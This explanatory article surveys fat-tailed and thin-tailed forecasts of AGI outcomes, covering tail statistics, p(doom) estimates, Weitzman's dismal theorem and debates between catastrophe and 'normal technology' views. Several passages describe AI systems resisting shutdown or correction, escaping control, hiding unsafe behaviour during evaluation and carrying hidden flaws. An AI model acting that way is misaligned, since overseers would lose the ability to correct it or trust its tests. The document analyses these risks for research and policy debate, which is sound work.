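# Fat-tailed and thin-tailed expectations about the outcomes of artificial general intelligence

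## Thin tails, fat tails and what counts as an outcome of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of its effects range from human extinction to an unprecedented rise in prosperity, with many less dramatic outcomes in between. Researchers, forecasters and the public disagree about how likely the two extremes are. They often use terms from statistics, calling expectations "fat-tailed" if they give the extremes substantial probability and "thin-tailed" if they give them very little.

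The meaning of AGI is unsettled. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100% on tests that psychologists built for people. Musser (2026) wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. An estimate of the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe therefore depends a good deal on what the forecaster means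 by AGI.

### Distributions, averages and tails

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 100%. When the outcome is a quantity, such as a number of deaths or a rate of economic growth, statisticians usually draw the distribution as a curve that is highest over the most likely values. The median is the value with half the probability below it and half above it. The mean, or average, is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability.

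In a lopsided distribution, the median and the mean can be far apart. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than about 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, more than sixty times as large. A few enormous plagues raise the mean without changing the median, so the mean doesn't describe a typical epidemic.

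The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its middle. The bell-shaped normal curve is the standard thin-tailed example. The Student-t curve is also bell-shaped but has fatter tails, and people use it when they must estimate how variable something is from limited data. Its tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets lower. The table compares the two curves, measuring distance from the middle in scale units, which for the normal curve are standard deviations.

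| Distance above the centre | Chance of landing beyond it, normal curve | Chance of landing beyond it, Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 16% | 20% |
| 2 units | 2.3% | 7% |
| 3 units | 0.13% | 2.9% |
| 5 units | about 3 in 10 million | about 8 in 1,000 |
| 10 units | about 1 in 10²³ | about 1 in 1,000 |

One unit out, the curves are hard to tell apart, and a modest sample of everyday observations would not settle which one produced it. Five units out, the Student-t chance is roughly 27,000 times the normal chance. This overstates the gap a little because the Student-t curve's standard deviation is about 1.7 scale units, but with each curve measured in its own standard deviations, the gap at five is still more than 5,000-fold. The most important difference is how fast the chances fall. Going from five units to ten cuts the Student-t chance about sevenfold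 and the normal chance by a factor of tens of quadrillions.

In strict statistical usage, a fat tail follows a power law, meaning that for large K the chance of exceeding K is roughly proportional to K^(−α), where the number α sets how fast the chance falls. For the Student-t curve above, α is 3, so each doubling of distance far out in the tail divides the chance by about eight. ("Heavy-tailed" sometimes means the same and sometimes a wider class.) Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) also distinguishes thin from fat tails by the average size of events larger than some high threshold K. Under thin tails, this average approaches K as K rises, so an event that exceeds K generally does so only slightly. Under a power law with α above 1, the average approaches α/(α−1) times K, which is 1.5K when α is 3 and more than 7K when α is 1.15.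 Someone who knows only that a disaster has exceeded K therefore knows little about its size.

*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, illustrates thin tails with the 100-metre dash, where a new record typically beats the old one by very little. Hurricane intensity follows the same pattern. The central pressure of Patricia, the most intense hurricane on record, was only about 1% below the previous low. Damage varies much more among the worst storms. Hurricane Katrina's adjusted losses were 10% above those of the next most damaging storm since 1980, which were 44% above those of the third. When Conte and Kelly fitted a normal curve to US hurricane damage, it put only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 had exceeded that amount.

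### What people mean by "fat tails" when they discuss AGI

The phrase "fat-tailed" can describe one person's distribution over outcomes, the spread of probability estimates across people, or the sizes of harmful events. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

The debate is usually about how much probability one person gives to extreme outcomes. A forecaster who thinks about the world some decades after AGI divides 100% among the futures that seem possible. Writers on AI safety often call this risk fat-tailed without having measured a curve. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes "fat-tailed risk where worst-case losses dwarf average performance" and also grants that the field lacks the actuarial data needed to set a numerical safety threshold. This description is a judgement about how bad a failure could be, and it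 may well be right, but nobody has estimated an α for it.

Lists of "p(doom)" estimates show the spread across people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) as a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existentially catastrophic outcome, and notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. Such outcomes generally include extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and an online community interested in rationality. By December 2023 it was common enough in the technology industry that Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained it as slang. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

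LeCun and Yudkowsky are each nearly certain, so the width of that range comes entirely from the disagreement between them. Averages across people can also mislead. If nine people say 1% and the tenth person says 91%, their mean is 10%, which none of them believes, and their median is 1%.

Some of the spread comes from people using the same term for different events rather than from disagreement. In an invented exchange in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong essay and comment thread, one speaker puts doom at about 5%, meaning extinction, but privately thinks humanity is 95% likely to lose control of its future. The listener assumes the 5% covers both. Real estimates also vary with the definition. In 2023 Christiano gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most people dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its prospects in that period.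 Any of the three could appear on a list as "Christiano's p(doom)". Christiano added that the answers changed from day to day, perhaps from 33% to 66%.

Of the subjects discussed here, only the sizes of harmful events have data to which a distribution can be fitted. In addition to the work on epidemics, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examined about 2,000 years of wars and estimated that the true mean death toll is considerably larger than the recorded average. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) argues that a single power law could plausibly describe losses from cyber incidents of all sizes, including those above $100 billion, but concedes that a proper test would need many more large events than the literature contains. The record for AI is even shorter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study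 of insurance for AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising, from a 2022 case in which an airline's chatbot made up a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. It concludes only that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers do little to control the worst risks. None of these datasets includes an event caused by AGI, so using them to forecast one requires a further argument that AGI would produce harms in a similar way.

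People often mix in a fourth question, which is when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. That forecast is compatible with any view of what follows. A person can expect AGI next year and a fairly ordinary world afterwards, or expect it in 2100 and extinction soon after. One comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* suggests splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. The split is useful because very different beliefs can give the same p(doom). Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance this century, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it comes, arrives at 5%, as does someone who is certain of AGI and gives catastrophe a 5% chance.

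### Two ends, two humps and a ceiling

The outcomes of AGI have a good tail as well as a bad one, although discussions of tail risk usually concern losses. A forecaster might give a large probability to the good extreme, such as the end of most disease and poverty, and almost none to the bad one, or the reverse, or might give weight to both. Asking only for p(doom) doesn't record how likely the forecaster thinks the good extreme is. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of leading AI companies have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10% to 25% and continue to build the technology. High hopes for the good extreme could explain this, but so could competition between the companies.

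Both curves in the table have a single hump, with the most likely outcomes in the middle, but expectations about AGI can have two humps. Suppose someone gives 45% to a terrible future, 45% to a wonderful one and 10% to everything in between. The mean falls between the two humps, at a middling future that the forecaster thinks unlikely. People do describe such a view as fat-tailed, but the term fits badly because most of the probability is at the extremes.

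Extinction either happens or does not, so it has a probability but no tail. Raising that probability from 2% to 20% makes extinction ten times as likely without making any tail fatter in the power-law sense. A forecaster could instead estimate the number of deaths, which can take many values, but it cannot exceed the number of people alive. Conte and Kelly note that a distribution with an upper bound is not strictly fat-tailed, although it can come arbitrarily close if the bound is high enough.

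The bound hardly matters for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb show that the bounded curve and an unbounded power law are indistinguishable until death tolls approach the bound, which is the world population (7.7 billion in 2020), and the tolls in their data stay below about 150 million. Extinction, however, is a toll equal to the bound, where the power law that describes past plagues well is least trustworthy. "Fat-tailed" is therefore best read loosely when applied to extinction, as meaning that the probability is too large to ignore.

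Reducing the outcome to a yes-or-no question also loses information. Asking whether AI will kill more than 10% of humanity, for example, ignores how far above 10% the toll might go. Taleb objects to treating "collapse" or "disaster" as a yes-or-no event because, under fat tails, there is no typical disaster. Forecasters still prefer such questions, understandably, because the answers can be scored later.

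### Four views of the outcomes

People hold four broad views about the outcomes of AGI. The first is that the extremes at both ends, catastrophe and transformation, are each likely enough to affect decisions now, even if neither is the most likely result. The second is that outcomes will be ordinary, with AGI changing the world at roughly the pace and scale of earlier technologies. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes some sceptics who come close to this view when they call AI takeover speculative, distant or physically constrained compared with other threats, though someone can doubt a takeover without predicting an ordinary future. The third view, held by people with estimates like Yudkowsky's, is that catastrophe is the expected result of building AGI rather than a tail outcome. If they are right, survival is the unlikely case, and advice about preparing for unlikely disasters misdescribes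 the problem. The fourth view is that the probabilities are too poorly grounded to use. In one version that *Why They Disagree* records, people argue that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. They can decline to give a number without thinking that the risk is low.

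## How uncertainty makes tails fat, and when tails decide the average

There is no record of AGI outcomes to fit a distribution to, so calling the distribution fat-tailed requires some other reason. The best-known candidate comes from climate economics, where Martin Weitzman argued that even a thin-tailed quantity has a fat-tailed forecast if the forecaster doesn't know how variable it is. With further assumptions about how people value losses, the extreme tail can then outweigh everything else in the average. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) applies the argument to global warming and lists "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers it might fit.

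### From an unknown spread to a fat tail

Suppose a quantity follows a normal curve, and a forecaster knows its mean but not its standard deviation. If the forecaster thinks standard deviations of 1 and 3 are equally likely, the forecast is an average of two normal curves. The chance of a value more than 5 above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million on the narrow curve and 4.8% on the wide one, so the forecaster should say 2.4%. Someone who assumed a standard deviation of 2 would say 0.6%. Nearly all of the 2.4% comes from the possibility that the curve is wide.

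Combining two candidate curves still gives a thin tail in the strict sense, because far enough out the combined curve falls as fast as the wider of the two. Weitzman allows the standard deviation, s, to take any positive value. Before seeing data, the forecaster gives each value a weight proportional to s^(−k), where k is a positive number. These starting weights are called a prior. Very large values of s get little weight, but the weight falls only as a power of s. The justification is that someone who knows nothing about s should reach the same decisions whatever the units of measurement, and only weights of this form guarantee that.

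The forecaster then sees n independent observations and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the values of s that fit the data best. Averaging the normal curves with the new weights gives the predictive distribution, the forecast for the next observation. This is a Student-t curve, whose height far from the middle falls as distance to the power −(n + k). With k = 1, the usual choice, its degrees of freedom equal the number of observations, so the curve with three degrees of freedom in the previous section's table is the forecast after three observations. More data shrink the tail but never make it thin. After 30 observations, the chance of landing more than five scale units above the middle is about 1 in 86,000, still some 40 times the normal chance.

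Weitzman relies on a result by Michael Schwarz showing that the same power law appears for a very broad class of starting curves, not only normal ones. Some of these curves give extremes zero probability once s is known.

### The dismal theorem

The effect of such a tail on an average depends on how we value losses. Let C be future consumption, as a multiple of today's, after subtracting any damage. Weitzman starts from a standard formula for utility, C^(1−η)/(1−η), which measures how good a level of consumption is. Economists call it constant relative risk aversion, because a person's attitude to gambling a given share of their consumption doesn't depend on how rich they are. The parameter η measures how strongly they dislike risk. A plausible value is 2, which makes utility equal to −1/C. Going from today's consumption to unlimited consumption then adds 1 to utility, and losing half of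 today's consumption subtracts 1, so an even gamble between the two would leave average utility unchanged.

The uncertain quantity in the model is Y, the natural logarithm of C. Lowering Y by 1 cuts consumption by about 63%. The amount people today should give up to provide one more certain unit of consumption in the future is proportional to the average of e^(−ηY). If Y follows a normal curve with known mean μ and standard deviation s, that average is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. If s is unknown and Y follows a Student-t curve, the average is infinite, because far down the tail the value of an extra unit grows exponentially while probability falls only as a power of distance. With η = 2 and n + k = 4, going from Y = −10 to Y = −20 divides the probability density by about 16 and multiplies the value of an extra unit by about 485 million. When η is above 1, expected utility is also minus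 infinity, so the expected loss is not finite.

Uncertainty about the spread fattens both tails of the Student-t curve. Someone who cared only about average consumption, with no aversion to risk, would find that average infinite too, because of a tiny chance of enormous growth. For someone averse to risk, the lower tail determines expected utility.

At Y = −10, consumption is about 0.005% of today's, too little for anyone to live on. Weitzman therefore adds a floor at the level where people starve to death, and any floor above zero makes the average finite. The floor's height depends on a parameter λ, modelled on the "value of a statistical life" that economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Here λ represents something much vaguer, the value of civilisation or of life on Earth. With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 times annual consumption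 per person, and about 0.1% if λ is 1,000 times.

The "dismal theorem" describes what happens as λ rises and the floor sinks towards zero. It assumes that:

- aversion to risk stays above zero as consumption approaches zero;
- the logarithm of consumption equals a known mean plus an unknown scale s times a standardised random variable;
- the prior weights on s fall as a power of s;
- the forecaster has only finitely many observations.

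The amount people should give up for one more certain future unit then grows without limit, whatever the values of n and k.

A low enough floor makes the tail dominate whatever the amount of data, but once the floor is fixed, enough data bring the answer close to its true value and the extreme tail stops mattering. The theorem therefore matters most where data are scarce and the conceivable loss is close to total. Weitzman thought that climate change fit this description well and that asteroids fit it poorly, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. He made no such assessment of runaway computers, saying only that the other dangers felt less critical than climate change and that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

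### Objections and replies

William Nordhaus, who built one of the most widely used economic models of climate change, objected that the theorem implies absurd sums. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagined that society could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the world. Under constant relative risk aversion with η above 1 and no floor, society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive. Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad rather than infinitely bad.

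Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail can affect which policy is best without ruling out a best policy. Suppose planners must decide how far from a fault line to allow building. Looking only at earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance, they settle on 100 metres. They then include rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the safe distance rises but levels off, the tail has affected the best policy, but one still exists. If the distance rises to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and never levels off, there is no best policy, which is the situation the dismal theorem describes.

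To see which case is more realistic, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half occurred in 1.1% of country-years. Power laws fitted to this and a second dataset had exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the average would diverge only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is evidence about national disasters, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Nordhaus fitted a power law to the level of consumption, while the theorem has a power law in the logarithm of consumption, which is far fatter. A country in collapse can also still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, but nobody could provide either after a global collapse.

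In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) accepted the mathematics and reviewed the objections to its assumptions. Several economists had pointed out that even if the first unit of consumption sent to the future has infinite value, that doesn't justify sending everything, because each further unit is worth less. Millner replied that this assumes people can send consumption to the future with certainty. If catastrophe remains possible under every available policy, the average can diverge under all of them.

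The prior is easier to challenge. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives weights on s that fall exponentially, and the forecast then no longer has a power-law tail. The fatness of the tail therefore depends partly on the choice of convention for representing ignorance. With a normal starting curve, however, the average is still infinite under exponential weights, because the average for a known s contains e^(η²s²/2), which grows faster than the weights shrink.

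Changing the utility function removes the infinity. Millner proposed one proportional to (ν + C/η)^(1−η), where C is consumption and the positive constant ν keeps both utility and the value of an extra unit finite when consumption is zero. In a fat-tailed example, the value of a guaranteed future unit changed by a factor of about 100 million as ν went from 0.001 to 1, and changed little above 1. Conte and Kelly report that some empirical estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative, so it isn't clear which values are realistic.

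A limit on how bad utility can get also resolves the asteroid case, because a sufficiently improbable outcome then cannot change which of two policies is better. A 5% chance of extinction can still dominate the decision, since 5% of a finite loss can be large enough to outweigh everything else, even without a fat tail.

The lower limit on utility still needs a justification. Millner argues that how bad the end of humanity would be is both an ethical and an empirical question, and that surveying individuals may not answer it. Even if every person's utility has a lower limit, total utility across a varied population may have none, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, asks whether the value of civilisation is just the sum of the lives in it or something more.

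Weitzman's later papers dropped the infinity but kept the concern behind it. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called infinity "a side show" and said the real trouble was that any floor or limit replaces it with a finite number that depends heavily on details nobody knows. In an example from the 2009 paper, with η = 2 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should pay up to 83% of their consumption to remove the risk if λ is 1,000, but only up to 33% if λ is 100.

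The 2011 paper also compared two curves for how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Both had a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 1.4% on the power-law curve and about 7 in 10 million on the normal curve. People who agree about moderate warming can therefore disagree widely about extreme warming. Weitzman compared choosing between the curves to being a homeowner with two equally credible advisers, one who says full fire insurance is unnecessary because so few houses burn down and another who says it is essential. Tossing a coin would be a bad way to choose, because wrongly going without insurance is much worse than wrongly buying it. Similarly, someone evenly split between a thin tail and a fat one should lean towards the policy that suits the fat one.

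In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) derived the infinite result again in a simpler model with one ordinary outcome and one catastrophic one. He called it "an absurd result", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide. He conceded that there was no good answer to why the probability of catastrophe should fall as slowly as a power law, but he maintained that cutting emissions works partly as insurance and that an analysis that leaves out the tail may badly undervalue those cuts.

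Economists can roughly estimate how much the tail adds. Frank describes a study by Simon Dietz that let losses reach 99% of consumption. In a scenario where greenhouse gases stabilise, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $378 or $224, depending on assumptions about risk aversion and discounting (how much less future welfare counts than present welfare). A US government estimate with the same model was about $43, but it used a higher discount rate. The tail probably accounts for part of the gap, but the discount rate evidently mattered too, contrary to the strongest readings of the dismal theorem.

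Having time to learn also weakens the case for drastic early action. Conte and Kelly review models in which policymakers watch temperatures and adjust their policies. In these models, learning never makes the fat tail thin, but it often lets policymakers correct course before the worst happens. This argument is weaker for dangers that give less warning.

### Whether a disaster happens and how large it is

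Insurance decisions depend on both the probability and the size of losses, but many forecasts cover only the probability. Taleb's 2019 paper on binary forecasts distinguishes predicting whether a quantity will pass a threshold from predicting the payoff, which is what people gain or lose depending on how far past the threshold the quantity goes.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people next year. One believes the power-law exponent is 3, so such an epidemic would kill 1.5 million people on average. The other believes it is 1.15, which makes the average about 7.7 million. Their expected death tolls from such epidemics next year are therefore 15,000 and about 77,000. Their forecasts will get the same score whatever happens, because they gave the same probability and disagree only about how many people such an epidemic would kill.

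Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting tournaments, and his coauthors Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers answered this criticism in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They argued that improving probability estimates and raising awareness of systemic risk are compatible goals. They have a point, since calculating an expected loss requires probabilities. Tournament organizers can also ask about several thresholds, such as one million, ten million and 100 million deaths, and use the answers together to estimate the shape of the tail. Taleb's objection is still strong against using a single yes-or-no question to measure expected harm. A separate problem is whether anyone can check the very small probabilities at the highest thresholds.

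We can learn something about the size of epidemics from data. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to 72 epidemics and found an exponent below 1. An unbounded power law with such an exponent has no finite average, so the average is finite only because deaths cannot exceed the world's population. The estimate therefore depends on that limit, much as it depends on the starvation floor in Weitzman's model, but anyone can look up the world's population.

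A similar estimate for AGI would need many separate events, including a few large enough to lie in the tail, a common measure of harm, and some reason to think that the process producing the events was stable. Besides the missing actuarial data, Navaie notes that alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people, lacks well-defined failure modes and stable dynamics. Researchers can't collect the missing data by testing systems until a catastrophe occurs, and safer tests may mislead them because an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. In the Student-t derivation, n, the number of observations, is zero for AGI itself. Someone could count earlier technologies as observations, but much of the disagreement is about whether AGI belongs in the same distribution as electricity or the internet.

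### What carries over to AGI

The Student-t result and the dismal theorem are theorems, so they hold for anything that meets their assumptions. Applying them to AGI is an analogy, and making it a deduction would require choosing a quantity that measures outcomes, justifying some weight on every possible spread, and defending a utility function with no lower limit. If the outcome is extinction, the dismal theorem isn't needed, because the loss is fixed and only its probability is in doubt.

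The simpler arithmetic of averaging over different views still applies. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a view that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and gives 10% to a view that puts it at 20%. Their overall probability is about 2%. To get down to one in a million, they would have to be almost certain that the second view is wrong. The same holds for extremely good outcomes. This constrains confident forecasts in either direction, but the 10% and the 20% don't follow from any theorem.

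In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to explain heavy tails by the behaviour of AI systems instead of a forecaster's ignorance. The model uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump suddenly when conditions change smoothly. A control parameter fluctuates at random. While it is below a threshold, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state, with a loss that depends on the size of the jump. Perrier does not specify the parameter but suggests computing power, a system's degree of agency or the intensity of attacks on it. The main result is that the chance of a very large loss is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, so keeping the parameter well below the threshold would limit the risk of catastrophe.

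The proof assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. Even a thin-tailed parameter can then produce power-law losses, but the worst losses occur just past the threshold and get smaller further on, which is an odd picture of AI risk. Perrier's working example doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is a power of that jump, it has a power-law tail only if the parameter already has one. The heavy tail is therefore mostly an input to the model, though it looks like a result. Perrier calls it a "toy model" and fits it to no data, so it isn't evidence that AI systems have dangerous thresholds, though they may well have them.

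In a 2026 proposal, Navaie draws on fat tails to argue that alignment research should report worst cases, whereas mainstream AI research mostly reports average performance. Navaie's reason is that a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time may fail disastrously in the remaining 0.1%. Navaie draws an analogy with fields such as aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The recommendation is sensible whenever rare failures can be much worse than common ones, whether or not they follow a power law.

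In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With so few papers, and only one person coding them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. None of the ten cited independent verification of its main claim. Nobody can test a general-purpose system on every possible input, so the worst failure that testers find shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

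## Arguments that AGI will bring extremes, and arguments that it will not

The likelihood of extreme outcomes depends on what could cause or prevent them, and can't be derived from the mathematics of tails alone. People who expect extremes point to AI systems that escape control, improve themselves or concentrate power, while people who expect ordinary outcomes point to slow adoption, persistent bottlenecks and society's tendency to correct problems.

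### Causes of extreme outcomes

The best-known route to catastrophe is that people build a very capable system with the wrong goals and then cannot regain control of it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning in five steps:

1. People struggle to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
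2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and keep itself running, because it can achieve little once someone switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
3. A system that is good at AI research could improve itself, and each improvement could make the next one easier.
4. When people notice that the system has the wrong goal and try to change it or shut it down, it resists.
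5. By then the system is far more capable than they are, so they fail.

Some researchers estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. The second step is persuasive if a system pursues a goal consistently over a long period, but whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

AI could also help people who want to cause a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to design thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. An attacker would still have to make and deliver the chemicals.

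Another danger is that many copies of one system fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one each year, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in ten million. Suppose instead that the agents are copies of one model with a hidden flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year that something triggers it everywhere. The average is still ten failures a year, but the tail is fatter, because no company has a failure in about 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 have one in the remaining year. Real companies are somewhere in between, since they use different models in different ways, and a developer who finds a flaw in time can fix every copy.

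Control could become dangerously concentrated even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, but a ruler who could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of it escaping control but could increase the risk of such a regime. For the regime to be permanent, one group would also have to stay ahead of its rivals or stop them from catching up.

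The good extreme depends on some of the same causes. If AI could do most scientific work, the number of researchers would no longer depend on how many people universities could train, and medicine, energy and manufacturing might advance much faster. Because growth compounds, an economy that grows 2% a year is 1.8 times its original size after 30 years, while one that grows 20% a year is about 237 times as large as it was. Whether AGI could bring growth anywhere near 20% a year is disputed, but evidence that AI is speeding up research is a reason to give more weight to both extremes.

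### Catastrophe as the expected result

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case that catastrophe is the default. They argue that everyone will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at nearly every mental task.

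Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers train AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well on the examples its developers give it. Nobody writes the system's goals by hand, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes and yet produced people who invented contraception. A system trained to be helpful could similarly end up wanting something that merely went along with helpfulness during training. They argue that a superintelligence with such a goal could destroy people without hating them, by using the energy and materials they depend on for its own ends. Developers could test their methods on weaker systems, but the methods would have to work the first time on a system able to defeat its developers.

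People who accept this argument reject the term "tail risk" because they think survival is the outcome that would need a special explanation. Yudkowsky often uses the example of a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, he argues, not knowing how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is no reason to spread probability evenly over good and bad outcomes. Calling catastrophe a tail risk also suggests responding with insurance or extra caution while development continues, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop development.

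They also object to single p(doom) figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, says that one number doesn't show whether the speaker thinks people can't prevent catastrophe or thinks they could but won't. The page adds that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify closing down the field, so their policy doesn't depend on near-certainty. It also denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident of the danger, calling that "an insane degree of confidence".

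One objection to the comparison with evolution is that developers can deliberately examine, test and retrain their systems, whereas evolution involves no deliberate correction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that understanding what people value is different from wanting it. Their argument is strongest on how little anyone knows about the goals that training produces. It is less convincing in concluding that goals developers did not intend would leave no room for people, because some errors would surely be tolerable, though current evidence cannot settle how many.

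### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for ordinary outcomes in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still bring enormous changes. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and they expect its economic and social effects to take decades.

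Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limits. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A prescription suggested that the doctor already suspected sepsis, so this input improved the test results but didn't help the tool spot new cases. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools cautiously. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, Narayanan and Kapoor found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

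Adoption also takes time where mistakes do less harm. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and are a poor guide to use now, although the difference between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

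Tasks that AI can't speed up set another limit. If a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients, doing everything else instantly still leaves six years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much valuable knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, which societies won't let anyone scale up rapidly. They also expect workers to move to the tasks that AI does badly as other tasks become cheap. People who expect extremes can reply that a sufficiently capable AI could also help with adoption, by redesigning factories or running offices. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

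Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing "the median outcome" and have not tried to quantify probabilities, which they consider unreliable in this field. A forecast of the median is compatible with a fat tail, as Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics illustrate. Narayanan and Kapoor go further than a median forecast by rejecting a sudden leap in AI's abilities and calling the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. But slow adoption alone doesn't show that catastrophe is very unlikely.

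In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy. An attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to change its procedures, so the danger from misuse depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders. Slow adoption could therefore delay most of the benefits of AI without delaying the worst attacks.

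### Whether feedback outruns bottlenecks

AI research could accelerate as AI does more of it, or slow down as discoveries get harder to make. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year. If each doubling after that takes 80% as long as the one before, because faster research more than compensates for harder problems, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 25% longer than the one before, they take about 33 years. A forecaster who can't tell which is closer to the truth should have a very wide range of expectations, for much the same reason as Weitzman's forecaster who didn't know the standard deviation.

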